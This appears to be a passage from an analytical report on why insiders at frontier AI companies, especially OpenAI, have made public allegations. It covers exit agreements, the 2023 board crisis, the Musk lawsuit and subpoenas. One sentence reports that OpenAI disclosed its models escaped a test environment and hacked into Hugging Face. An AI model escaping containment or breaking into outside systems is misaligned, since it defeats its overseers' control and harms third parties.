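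People with this background at Anthropic did object in 2026, but mostly to the race between companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety: "This is not about one particular company." He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's that summer partly through luck. Hiring therefore explains warnings, which came from people at both companies, better than it explains allegations.

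Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If safety-minded staff are becoming a smaller share of each company, the hiring explanation predicts fewer accusers per employee. The rate has fallen at OpenAI, but Anthropic's only named accuser appeared after the company had grown past 5,000 people.

### Whether concern is now common to all the companies

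*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July 2026 letter, warned that automated AI research might push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

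The website listed 1,171 signers soon after the launch. The copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. None gave xAI as their employer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later put OpenAI's total at 394, probably from a later count, since Willison reported 1,324 signers by early August.

OpenAI accounted for 29% of the first day's signers, compared with 85% of the 2024 letter's. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees and Anthropic 5,000, between 8% and 10% of OpenAI's staff and about 11% of Anthropic's signed. The signers included recruiters, salespeople and infrastructure engineers. OpenAI's staff are no longer more willing than Anthropic's to express concern about AI, if they ever were.

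Signing carried little risk, however. Employees were agreeing with their bosses, and the request went to the government, so nobody had to criticise an employer. Dario Amodei signed, as did Google's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

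The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown either. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some employees evidently saw a risk in publicly signing even a statement that their chief executive had signed.

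Several people who had signed on to a general concern about AI soon took the much larger risk of making allegations under their own names. At least six of the eight people who did so in the second half of 2026 were signers: Robinson, Korbak, Wang and Balesni at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori at Google. Relative to the number of signers, named accusers were about as common at Google (3 accusers for 191 signers) as at OpenAI (4 for 330), and much rarer at Anthropic (1 for 533), which had the most signers.

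## The view that OpenAI's exit agreements provoked the allegations

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who think this led to more public allegations argue that the agreement held back criticism until OpenAI released people from it, and that its terms were bad enough to cause a scandal themselves. Otherwise, such a promise would be expected to leave OpenAI with fewer public accusers than its rivals.

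### How the agreement worked

OpenAI has asked departing employees to sign exit agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The early agreements did not threaten anyone's equity. One person who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, commented under the post that they had no equity to lose. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the threat to equity dated from 2019.

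Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described the later version for Vox after seeing a copy. Its non-disparagement clause had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts. Employees also had to "now and forever keep the terms" confidential, so mentioning the clause would break the agreement. A separate letter told departing employees to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

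In two cases that Piper reviewed for a second story, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and OpenAI refused. Another declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent papers with a different threat, that anyone who didn't sign could not take part in future share sales. He would still have owned his equity, but he might never have been able to sell it.

An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, but those deals usually offer money the employee has not yet earned, while OpenAI was offering to let people keep equity they already had.

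Not everyone who signed felt equally constrained by the clause. A former employee who later worked at METR, the outside evaluator, commented on the LessWrong post that it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said that if it affected them at all, it was because they wanted a reputation for keeping agreements.

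### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's apology

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit papers so that he could criticise the company later, and in doing so risked losing equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered him little protection.

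Because he had not signed, he could talk openly about an agreement that signers could not acknowledge. Piper's first story appeared on May 17, and Sam Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. He added that he had not known about the provision but should have.

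Piper's second story, on May 22, made that hard to accept in full. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity as leverage over former employees. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Kwon signed a letter containing the 60-day demand. A chief executive may sign incorporation papers without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove that Altman knew. But Kwon admitted that his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke. OpenAI was also still telling a departing employee that spring that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

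OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. In August Altman added that OpenAI had voided its right to cancel the vested equity of former employees who spoke out, a right he said it had never used (Press Herald, 2024). Senators had also asked whether OpenAI would give up its power to exclude critics from share sales. OpenAI only repeated in its reply that it would not cancel equity.

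### The complaint to the securities regulator

A lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements were illegal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The press obtained the letter in July 2024. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint, which relied on an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the regulator.

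In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. It also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and require it to tell past and current staff about their rights.

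OpenAI said in its defence that it had already changed its exit paperwork. In response, the letter cited the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, when the SEC penalised the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording.

Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, asking for the revised agreements, how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His staff had already requested records twice in July without receiving them, according to Press Herald.

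No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements has become public. This is weak evidence that they were legal, because the SEC investigates in private and may drop a case for many reasons. The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff assist SEC investigations but required them to give up any reward, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The complaint against OpenAI alleged a similar term.

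### What the dates show

The agreement could have affected the number of allegations in three ways, each with its own timing.

- **Suppression:** allegations should be rare before May 2024, and should come from people who had not signed.
- **Release:** allegations should jump soon after OpenAI freed its former employees, and should come from people who had left earlier.
- **Grievance:** complaints should be about the agreement itself, should start when it became public, and should fade after OpenAI dropped it.

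Two cases are consistent with the view that the exit agreements suppressed criticism. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly criticised the company during the board crisis of November 2023 and later said he had never signed one. Kokotajlo had not signed one either. However, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also had no well-known named accusers in early 2024, so the silence at OpenAI before May does not need a special explanation.

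Jacob Hilton is the one clear example of someone who spoke out after OpenAI released him from his exit agreement. He signed the "right to warn" letter on June 4, less than two weeks after the company announced the change. Of OpenAI's fourteen named accusers, only two others, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, had left before the change and made their allegations after it. Jan Leike posted his criticism on May 17, before OpenAI had released anyone. The other ten were still at OpenAI, or had yet to join, when the company dropped the clause.

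With the letter's former OpenAI signers added, apart from Kokotajlo, release from the exit agreements could have freed a total of seven people to speak. If 500 people had signed exit agreements, seven would be 1.4% of them (7 ÷ 500), and some of the seven may never have signed one.

One reason the number is small is that OpenAI lifted only part of the restriction. The former employee at METR noted that ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything a person sees inside a company. Ending a non-disparagement clause therefore frees people to give opinions and discuss public facts, but not to describe, for example, a test the company skipped. That fits the signers' June 2024 letter, which was general and gave little detail about OpenAI.

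Releasing staff from the agreements could also have had a slower effect, by letting everyone who left after May 2024 speak without risking their equity. But permission to criticise was evidently not enough, because Anthropic began removing its own non-disparagement terms in June 2024 and had no well-known named accuser until November 2026.

The view that the exit agreements provoked the allegations fits those from mid-2024 better than those from other periods. Kokotajlo's allegation was about the agreements, the June letter asked companies to drop such terms, and the SEC complaint was almost entirely about them. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, also noted in a letter to Altman that the insiders' letter had followed the revelations about the agreements. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team in the same weeks, which could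 also have provoked the allegations. The content of the complaints is stronger evidence, since the people who made them said what they were objecting to.

Grievance over the exit agreements explains much less of what happened after that summer. Kokotajlo is the only one of the fourteen whose best-known allegation was about the agreement. The others complained about computing power, security, copyright, subpoenas, advertising and military work, among other things. Without the agreements, OpenAI would probably still have had most of its named accusers, though there might have been no open letter or SEC complaint.

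The October 2026 dispute was also about what insiders may say, but it concerned the confidentiality duties of current staff. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports Mikita Balesni's account that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI has repeatedly denied the allegations made by Balesni and his two colleagues. The 2024 agreement may have made people quicker to believe the worst of OpenAI, but it did not cause the firings.

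### Five people out of 500

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to measure how many people the agreement had silenced. It compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that over 500 might have signed it. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from it.

The writers borrowed their method from "warrant canaries", statements in which a company says that it has never received a secret government demand for data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. Similarly, as more former employees said they were free to criticise OpenAI, the silence of the rest would become more noticeable. The writers worried most about people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, where they might have to judge OpenAI while under a duty not to criticise it.

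Their figures do not show that 495 people were still bound. The 500 came from a list of former employees rather than from signed papers, and Irving and at least two others on the original list turned out not to have signed. Commenters also gave reasons why released people might say nothing:

- One person's email from OpenAI ended the non-disparagement clause but not the duty to keep it secret. They asked the company for permission before mentioning the release, and suspected that others were staying quiet for the same reason.
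- Hilton thought that most people did not want to associate themselves with a controversy, and that many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway. Some might never have noticed the clause.
- Piper wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change all told her later that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. Those who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but could get a release by asking.

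Piper's evidence is the strongest, because it comes from people who had no reason to announce anything publicly. She could have missed a few senior people, and the post's writers still found the silence of those in policy jobs surprising. The count better shows how rarely former employees comment on their employer than how many of them OpenAI was still holding to their promise.

### Terms at the other companies

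Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements too. After people on LessWrong brought them up in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

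McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee disputed this, saying that their agreement had explicitly forbidden them to discuss its existence. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. So both companies had kept some of these promises secret, and Anthropic acknowledged its own weeks after OpenAI's scandal, only when outsiders asked.

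The main difference was how much money people could lose by refusing to sign. An OpenAI employee could lose millions of dollars already earned, while someone offered a severance agreement at Anthropic could lose perhaps a few months' pay. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one person who left Anthropic in 2023 said they had never received such an agreement. This helps explain why only OpenAI's terms became a national scandal, but it also means Anthropic's insiders had less to fear from speaking out before 2024.

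Google DeepMind's best-known restriction limits where people can work next. According to press reports in April 2025, some staff in Britain had non-compete terms lasting six months to a year, during which Google kept paying them not to join a rival. California generally refuses to enforce such terms. A non-compete does not forbid criticism, but a researcher still on the payroll has a good reason to delay it. Such terms might delay an allegation by a year, but they could not explain the two years in which DeepMind had no well-known named accuser.

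Sofia Liguori described a lifelong bar on criticising Google, which, if the account is accurate, is much closer to OpenAI's clause. One commenter on the LessWrong post described a "way more normal and time-bounded" term with Alphabet, Google's parent company, that limited recruiting its staff or customers. Both accounts could be right, since contracts vary by country, job and date.

Meta went furthest in publicly enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams had signed one when she left Facebook in 2017, and in March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her memoir and disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not rule on whether her claims were true, and the order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, which became a bestseller. That September a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta replied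 that the figure came from the agreement she had signed and that the company had not made her pay.

Meta enforced its clause against a former employee who had left eight years earlier, whereas OpenAI dropped most of its own clauses soon after the press exposed them. The Meta case drew more attention to her allegations, much as the exit papers did for OpenAI's critics, but it did not lead to a series of complaints from Meta's AI researchers. A harsh contract may cause wider anger only when many colleagues discover they have signed the same one.

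xAI's exit terms are not publicly known. Benjamin De Kraker's account of an order to delete a post concerns a current employee. If it is typical, xAI controls what staff say through the threat of dismissal, which would no longer work on people who have left.

Outsiders cannot properly compare these companies' current terms because none is known to publish its standard exit agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised not to enforce their old clauses, except in mutual agreements. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, so any frontier developer could propose similar ones.

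### Anthropic's founders

In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Hilton made a "strong guess" that the exception for mutual agreements covered the people who had left to start Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior staff. Piper wrote that Ilya Sutskever had a mutual agreement and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. Another commenter asked whether readers should therefore assume that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and McCandlish were still barred from criticising OpenAI.

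Hilton and Piper knew more about the agreements than most people, but neither claimed to have seen the founders' contracts. According to NDTV (2024), OpenAI confirmed only that it would keep to mutual agreements, and did not name anyone. The founders' friendly departure in 2020 is consistent with the suggestion, but they may instead have wanted to avoid a public fight while starting a company.

If, as suggested, a clause kept Anthropic's founders quiet about OpenAI, then OpenAI's share of the allegations is harder to explain. The founders left partly because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, so the clause would have silenced some of OpenAI's best-informed potential accusers without stopping anyone from criticising Anthropic.

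## The view that OpenAI's governance crises brought allegations out

On this view, the public has heard so much from OpenAI's insiders because of a series of public fights over who controls the company. In such a fight, employees have to choose a side, reporters want to hear from them, and some may end up as witnesses. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was one of these fights, and it led several of the company's former leaders to testify. A court can order people to answer questions that their contracts discourage them from discussing anywhere else. A company whose leader nobody can challenge could behave just as badly without its employees being drawn into such a fight.

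### The board dispute of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of its six members made the decision: co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They gave the public no examples of this lack of candor. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

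The crisis therefore began with nearly all of OpenAI's staff publicly supporting the chief executive. They had money at stake, since the firing coincided with a tender offer for employees' shares, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The best-known accusation from a former employee that week came from Geoffrey Irving, by then at Google DeepMind, who wrote that Altman had lied to him.

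In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the firing and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The firm did find a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Both accounts could be right, because directors can stop believing a chief executive without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

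Toner and McCauley were directors rather than employees, so their statements do not count as allegations by insiders. Those statements may still have encouraged insiders to speak. Toner's interview appeared a week before the open letter of June 2024, and that September she testified at the same Senate hearing as William Saunders. But Jan Leike had already criticised OpenAI eleven days before the interview, and the scandal over exit terms was then at its height, so the dates cannot show how much influence she had.

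### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman, and he took his complaints to it in private. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When the independent directors asked him for screenshots, he sent them a 52-page memo that opened with the claim that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". He testified in October 2025 that he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

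The memo is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, but much of its content was secondhand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. She had also passed on another executive's account of why Altman left an earlier job at the startup investor Y Combinator, which Sutskever did not check. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever said under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though no new facts had changed his view.

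Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and had at times been deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board.

The witnesses had not always been on the same side. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had once supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that praised Anthropic. He also called the process that led to Altman's removal "rushed", which he attributed to the directors' inexperience. Because he criticized both sides, his testimony is more believable than a purely partisan account would be.

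The Wall Street Journal had reported parts of the memo's story before the deposition, but Sutskever had made no public accusation. If Piper was right that he and OpenAI had agreed not to disparage each other, the lawsuit brought out criticism he had promised not to volunteer.

### The nonprofit and the former employees' brief

OpenAI's next dispute was about whether the nonprofit would keep control. The company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

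In April 2025, twelve former employees offered the judge in Musk's case a brief opposing this change. The law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) lists their names. Five were already public critics: Daniel Kokotajlo, Saunders, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright. The other seven appear in neither of the earlier tables of named insiders, so the brief brought out new public critics.

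One of the seven, Todor Markov, called Altman a "person of low integrity" in a separate statement, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI said in response to the brief that its nonprofit would remain. The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court. The brief had no legal effect, but anyone could read it.

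OpenAI's nonprofit structure let these critics say that the company was breaking a legal duty, whereas someone who thinks Meta puts profit before safety has a moral complaint, and perhaps a political one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's case that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors must be faithful to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony was standard law. The campaign group Encode (2024) had similarly argued in a court filing that OpenAI's charitable status amounted to "binding commitments to the public".

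State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect a charity's assets. Employees generally cannot, so they had a good reason to publish their concerns and try to persuade an official who could. Former staff made such an appeal less than two weeks after the brief, in an open letter that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, according to Fortune.

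The officials took the matter seriously. Delaware's attorney general spent more than a year on it and hired an independent financial adviser, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half. Both allowed a revised plan to go ahead in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), still controlled by the nonprofit.

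The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee on the nonprofit's board can stop a product's release. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board came closest to doing so in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated five days later.

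### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in February 2024, withdrew the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. When Musk first sued, the law professor Anupam Chander told Fortune (2024) that the claims were unlikely to succeed, but that winning might not be his goal, since the suit put his version of events on the record.

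During the three-week trial in April and May 2026, the public also learned about Brockman's private journal and the founders' emails and text messages, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. McCauley testified by video that Altman had misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said there had been no single cause for his firing.

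Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and signed the former employees' brief, gave the most direct testimony about safety. She said under oath that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint in 2024, and Microsoft, after first denying it, had already acknowledged that Bing ran small tests in India with an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed them. Campbell said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

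She also told the jury that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Musk owned xAI when he brought the case, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to harm a competitor. His lawyers had a strong reason to look for embarrassing material at OpenAI, and nobody in the trial had a comparable reason to examine xAI's safety work. The public therefore gained a great deal of evidence about OpenAI, which Musk's own witness rated above xAI. The amount of evidence is not a reason to think OpenAI was the worse of the two.

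The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission or whether Altman lied to the board.

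### The subpoenas

OpenAI used the lawsuit to investigate its critics. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company served two subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and many of the demands covered every funder they had ever had and all their communications about OpenAI's restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

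Calvin said OpenAI also wanted his communications with its former employees about California's SB 53 law. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported a similar demand. Both accused OpenAI of trying to burden or intimidate its critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind such groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

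Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the subpoenas. The Decoder reported that he wrote "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might risk his career. He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

They could also have kept other insiders quiet, because a former employee who had talked to Encode in confidence now had to consider that OpenAI's lawyers might read the messages. A governance fight can discourage people from speaking as well as encourage them, and the people it discourages are much harder to count.

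### What people volunteered

The table separates what the main figures in these disputes chose to say from what they said under oath in Musk's case. Testifying does not prove that someone was unwilling to speak, because a court can require evidence from people who would have given it voluntarily. Campbell, for example, had already signed the brief.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Volunteered in public | Under oath in Musk's case |
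|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director | Podcast interview and a joint article with McCauley, May 2024 | Video testimony |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Joint article with Toner | Video deposition |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist and director | No accusation; sent his memo privately | Deposition in 2025, trial testimony in 2026 |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | No accusation; gave Sutskever screenshots privately | Recorded testimony |
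| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness | Signed the 2025 brief | Trial testimony |
| Todor Markov | Former employee | Signed the brief and added his own statement | |
| Joshua Achiam | Head of mission alignment | Post on X, October 2025 | |

OpenAI's most senior employees volunteered the least information. Sutskever and Murati knew more about how Altman ran the company than almost anyone who has criticised it, but the public would probably have heard little from either of them without the lawsuit. Equally senior people at other companies may have similar complaints that they have never had to testify about.

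The earlier count of named insiders includes only people who chose to make an allegation, so it rightly omits Sutskever and Murati. Markov belongs in it, and Campbell arguably does too. Adding both would raise OpenAI's share from 14 of 19 (74%) to 16 of 21 (76%).

### Who controls the other companies

Google DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent. Google turned them down in 2021, and the press reported the dispute only after the talks had ended. DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it has no board of its own that could defy Alphabet and no charitable mission that a state official could enforce. Its insiders have had no public dispute over control in which to take sides.

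Mark Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta means that no board can remove him, but courts have still forced the company to disclose internal documents. In a copyright case brought by authors, a judge unsealed messages in which Meta employees discussed downloading pirated books to train its Llama models. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a similar lawsuit. These cases revealed a good deal about training data, but neither produced anything like the testimony about Altman's honesty or OpenAI's safety reviews.

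xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, which lets a company weigh the public good against profit. It had given up that status by May 2024, according to press reports, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Musk controlled xAI before SpaceX bought it and still controls the combined company. Most of xAI's co-founders have left, but none has publicly tried to take the company away from him.

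Anthropic's governance structure is the closest to OpenAI's. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the board. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never opposed Anthropic's management. Anthropic's biggest public fight in 2026 was with the Pentagon, and it gave employees an outside opponent rather than a reason to oppose their own leaders.

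That may change now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day, but has since fallen closer to $1 trillion, as Nolan reported. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Some long-serving employees could probably meet that threshold alone. Investor lawsuits over misleading statements could also make internal documents public.

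If the governance explanation is right, allegations at Anthropic should become more common over the next few years even if its conduct stays the same. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters.

### Whether the crises were only a result of conduct

One objection is that OpenAI's leaders caused these crises. The board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, and former employees opposed the restructuring because they thought it broke a promise. If bad conduct led to the crises and the crises led to the allegations, then bad conduct is still the underlying cause, as in the first explanation.

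The objection is partly right. The fight of November 2023 probably would not have happened if the directors had trusted what Altman told them. But a chief executive's conduct leads to a crisis only if someone has the power to challenge it. OpenAI's board could fire its chief executive, unlike Meta's. If Zuckerberg or Musk had misled directors in the same way, there would probably have been only a few quiet resignations.

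The conduct that caused the crisis also differed from most of what insiders later complained about. The directors' main concern was whether Altman told them the truth, and a chief executive's honesty does not determine how thorough a company's safety tests are.

The crisis also seems to have made OpenAI's conduct worse, because the Superalignment team lost Sutskever's support and, according to most of Kahn's sources, became shorter of computing power. The fight over control helped create the problem Leike reported, so some of the evidence for worse conduct is also evidence for the effects of the crisis.

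### How many allegations had a link to a crisis

All fourteen named OpenAI insiders in the original count spoke after November 2023, as this explanation predicts, but the count excludes anyone who spoke before 2024. The evidence is also weaker because OpenAI was growing, releasing products faster and, until May 2024, using exit terms that discouraged criticism.

The subjects of the allegations are a better test of this view. Only Achiam's allegation was directly about one of these disputes. Leike's is partly linked to them through the loss of Sutskever's support. Leopold Aschenbrenner's is also partly linked, since he sent his security memo to board members and says that, before firing him, OpenAI asked about his actions during the board dispute. The other eleven complained about matters such as exit terms, copyright, advertising, military work and the treatment of safety staff. Saunders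 and Adler later signed the brief, but each would be on the list without it.

Allegations also appeared where there was no fight over control. Three people at Google DeepMind made allegations against Google over military contracts in 2026, and Shaya Zarkesh's letter about Anthropic concerned its safety policies rather than its ownership. At OpenAI, four people made allegations under their own names in October 2026, a year after the attorneys general had settled the restructuring and five months after the judge dismissed Musk's case.

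## The view that the pattern reflects who can afford to speak and who is heard

Insiders at all five companies may have had similar complaints, and those from OpenAI may have reached the public more often. A concern becomes a well-known allegation only if the insider raises it with someone, takes it outside the company, and gets the press or the public to notice. Some concerns drop out at each step.

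Small differences at each filter would multiply. OpenAI has had fourteen named accusers and Google DeepMind three, and both companies employ several thousand people. If concerns were equally common at both, the gap would require OpenAI concerns to be only about 1.7 times as likely as DeepMind ones to pass each of the three filters (1.67 × 1.67 × 1.67 = 4.7, and 14 ÷ 3 = 4.7). For Anthropic, which has had one named accuser, the factor would be about 2.4.

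### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this choice. People who think their organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. The easier it is to leave, the less reason they have to complain. Those who care most about quality often leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain from inside.

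AI researchers can leave more easily than most workers because companies compete to hire them. Hirschman's argument implies that most unhappy researchers will therefore change jobs quietly, as Anthropic's founders did in 2020 and most of OpenAI's departing safety staff did in 2024.

Hirschman also considered cases in which leaving doesn't free people from the harm. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, so they have a reason to keep objecting from outside. Someone who believes that OpenAI could cause a global catastrophe is in a similar position, since no new job would put them out of danger. This helps explain why people in the industry accuse former employers. It explains differences between the companies only if their staff differ in how much they fear AI, as the hiring explanation holds, or in how easily they can leave and what they would lose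 by speaking.

### Stock options and silence

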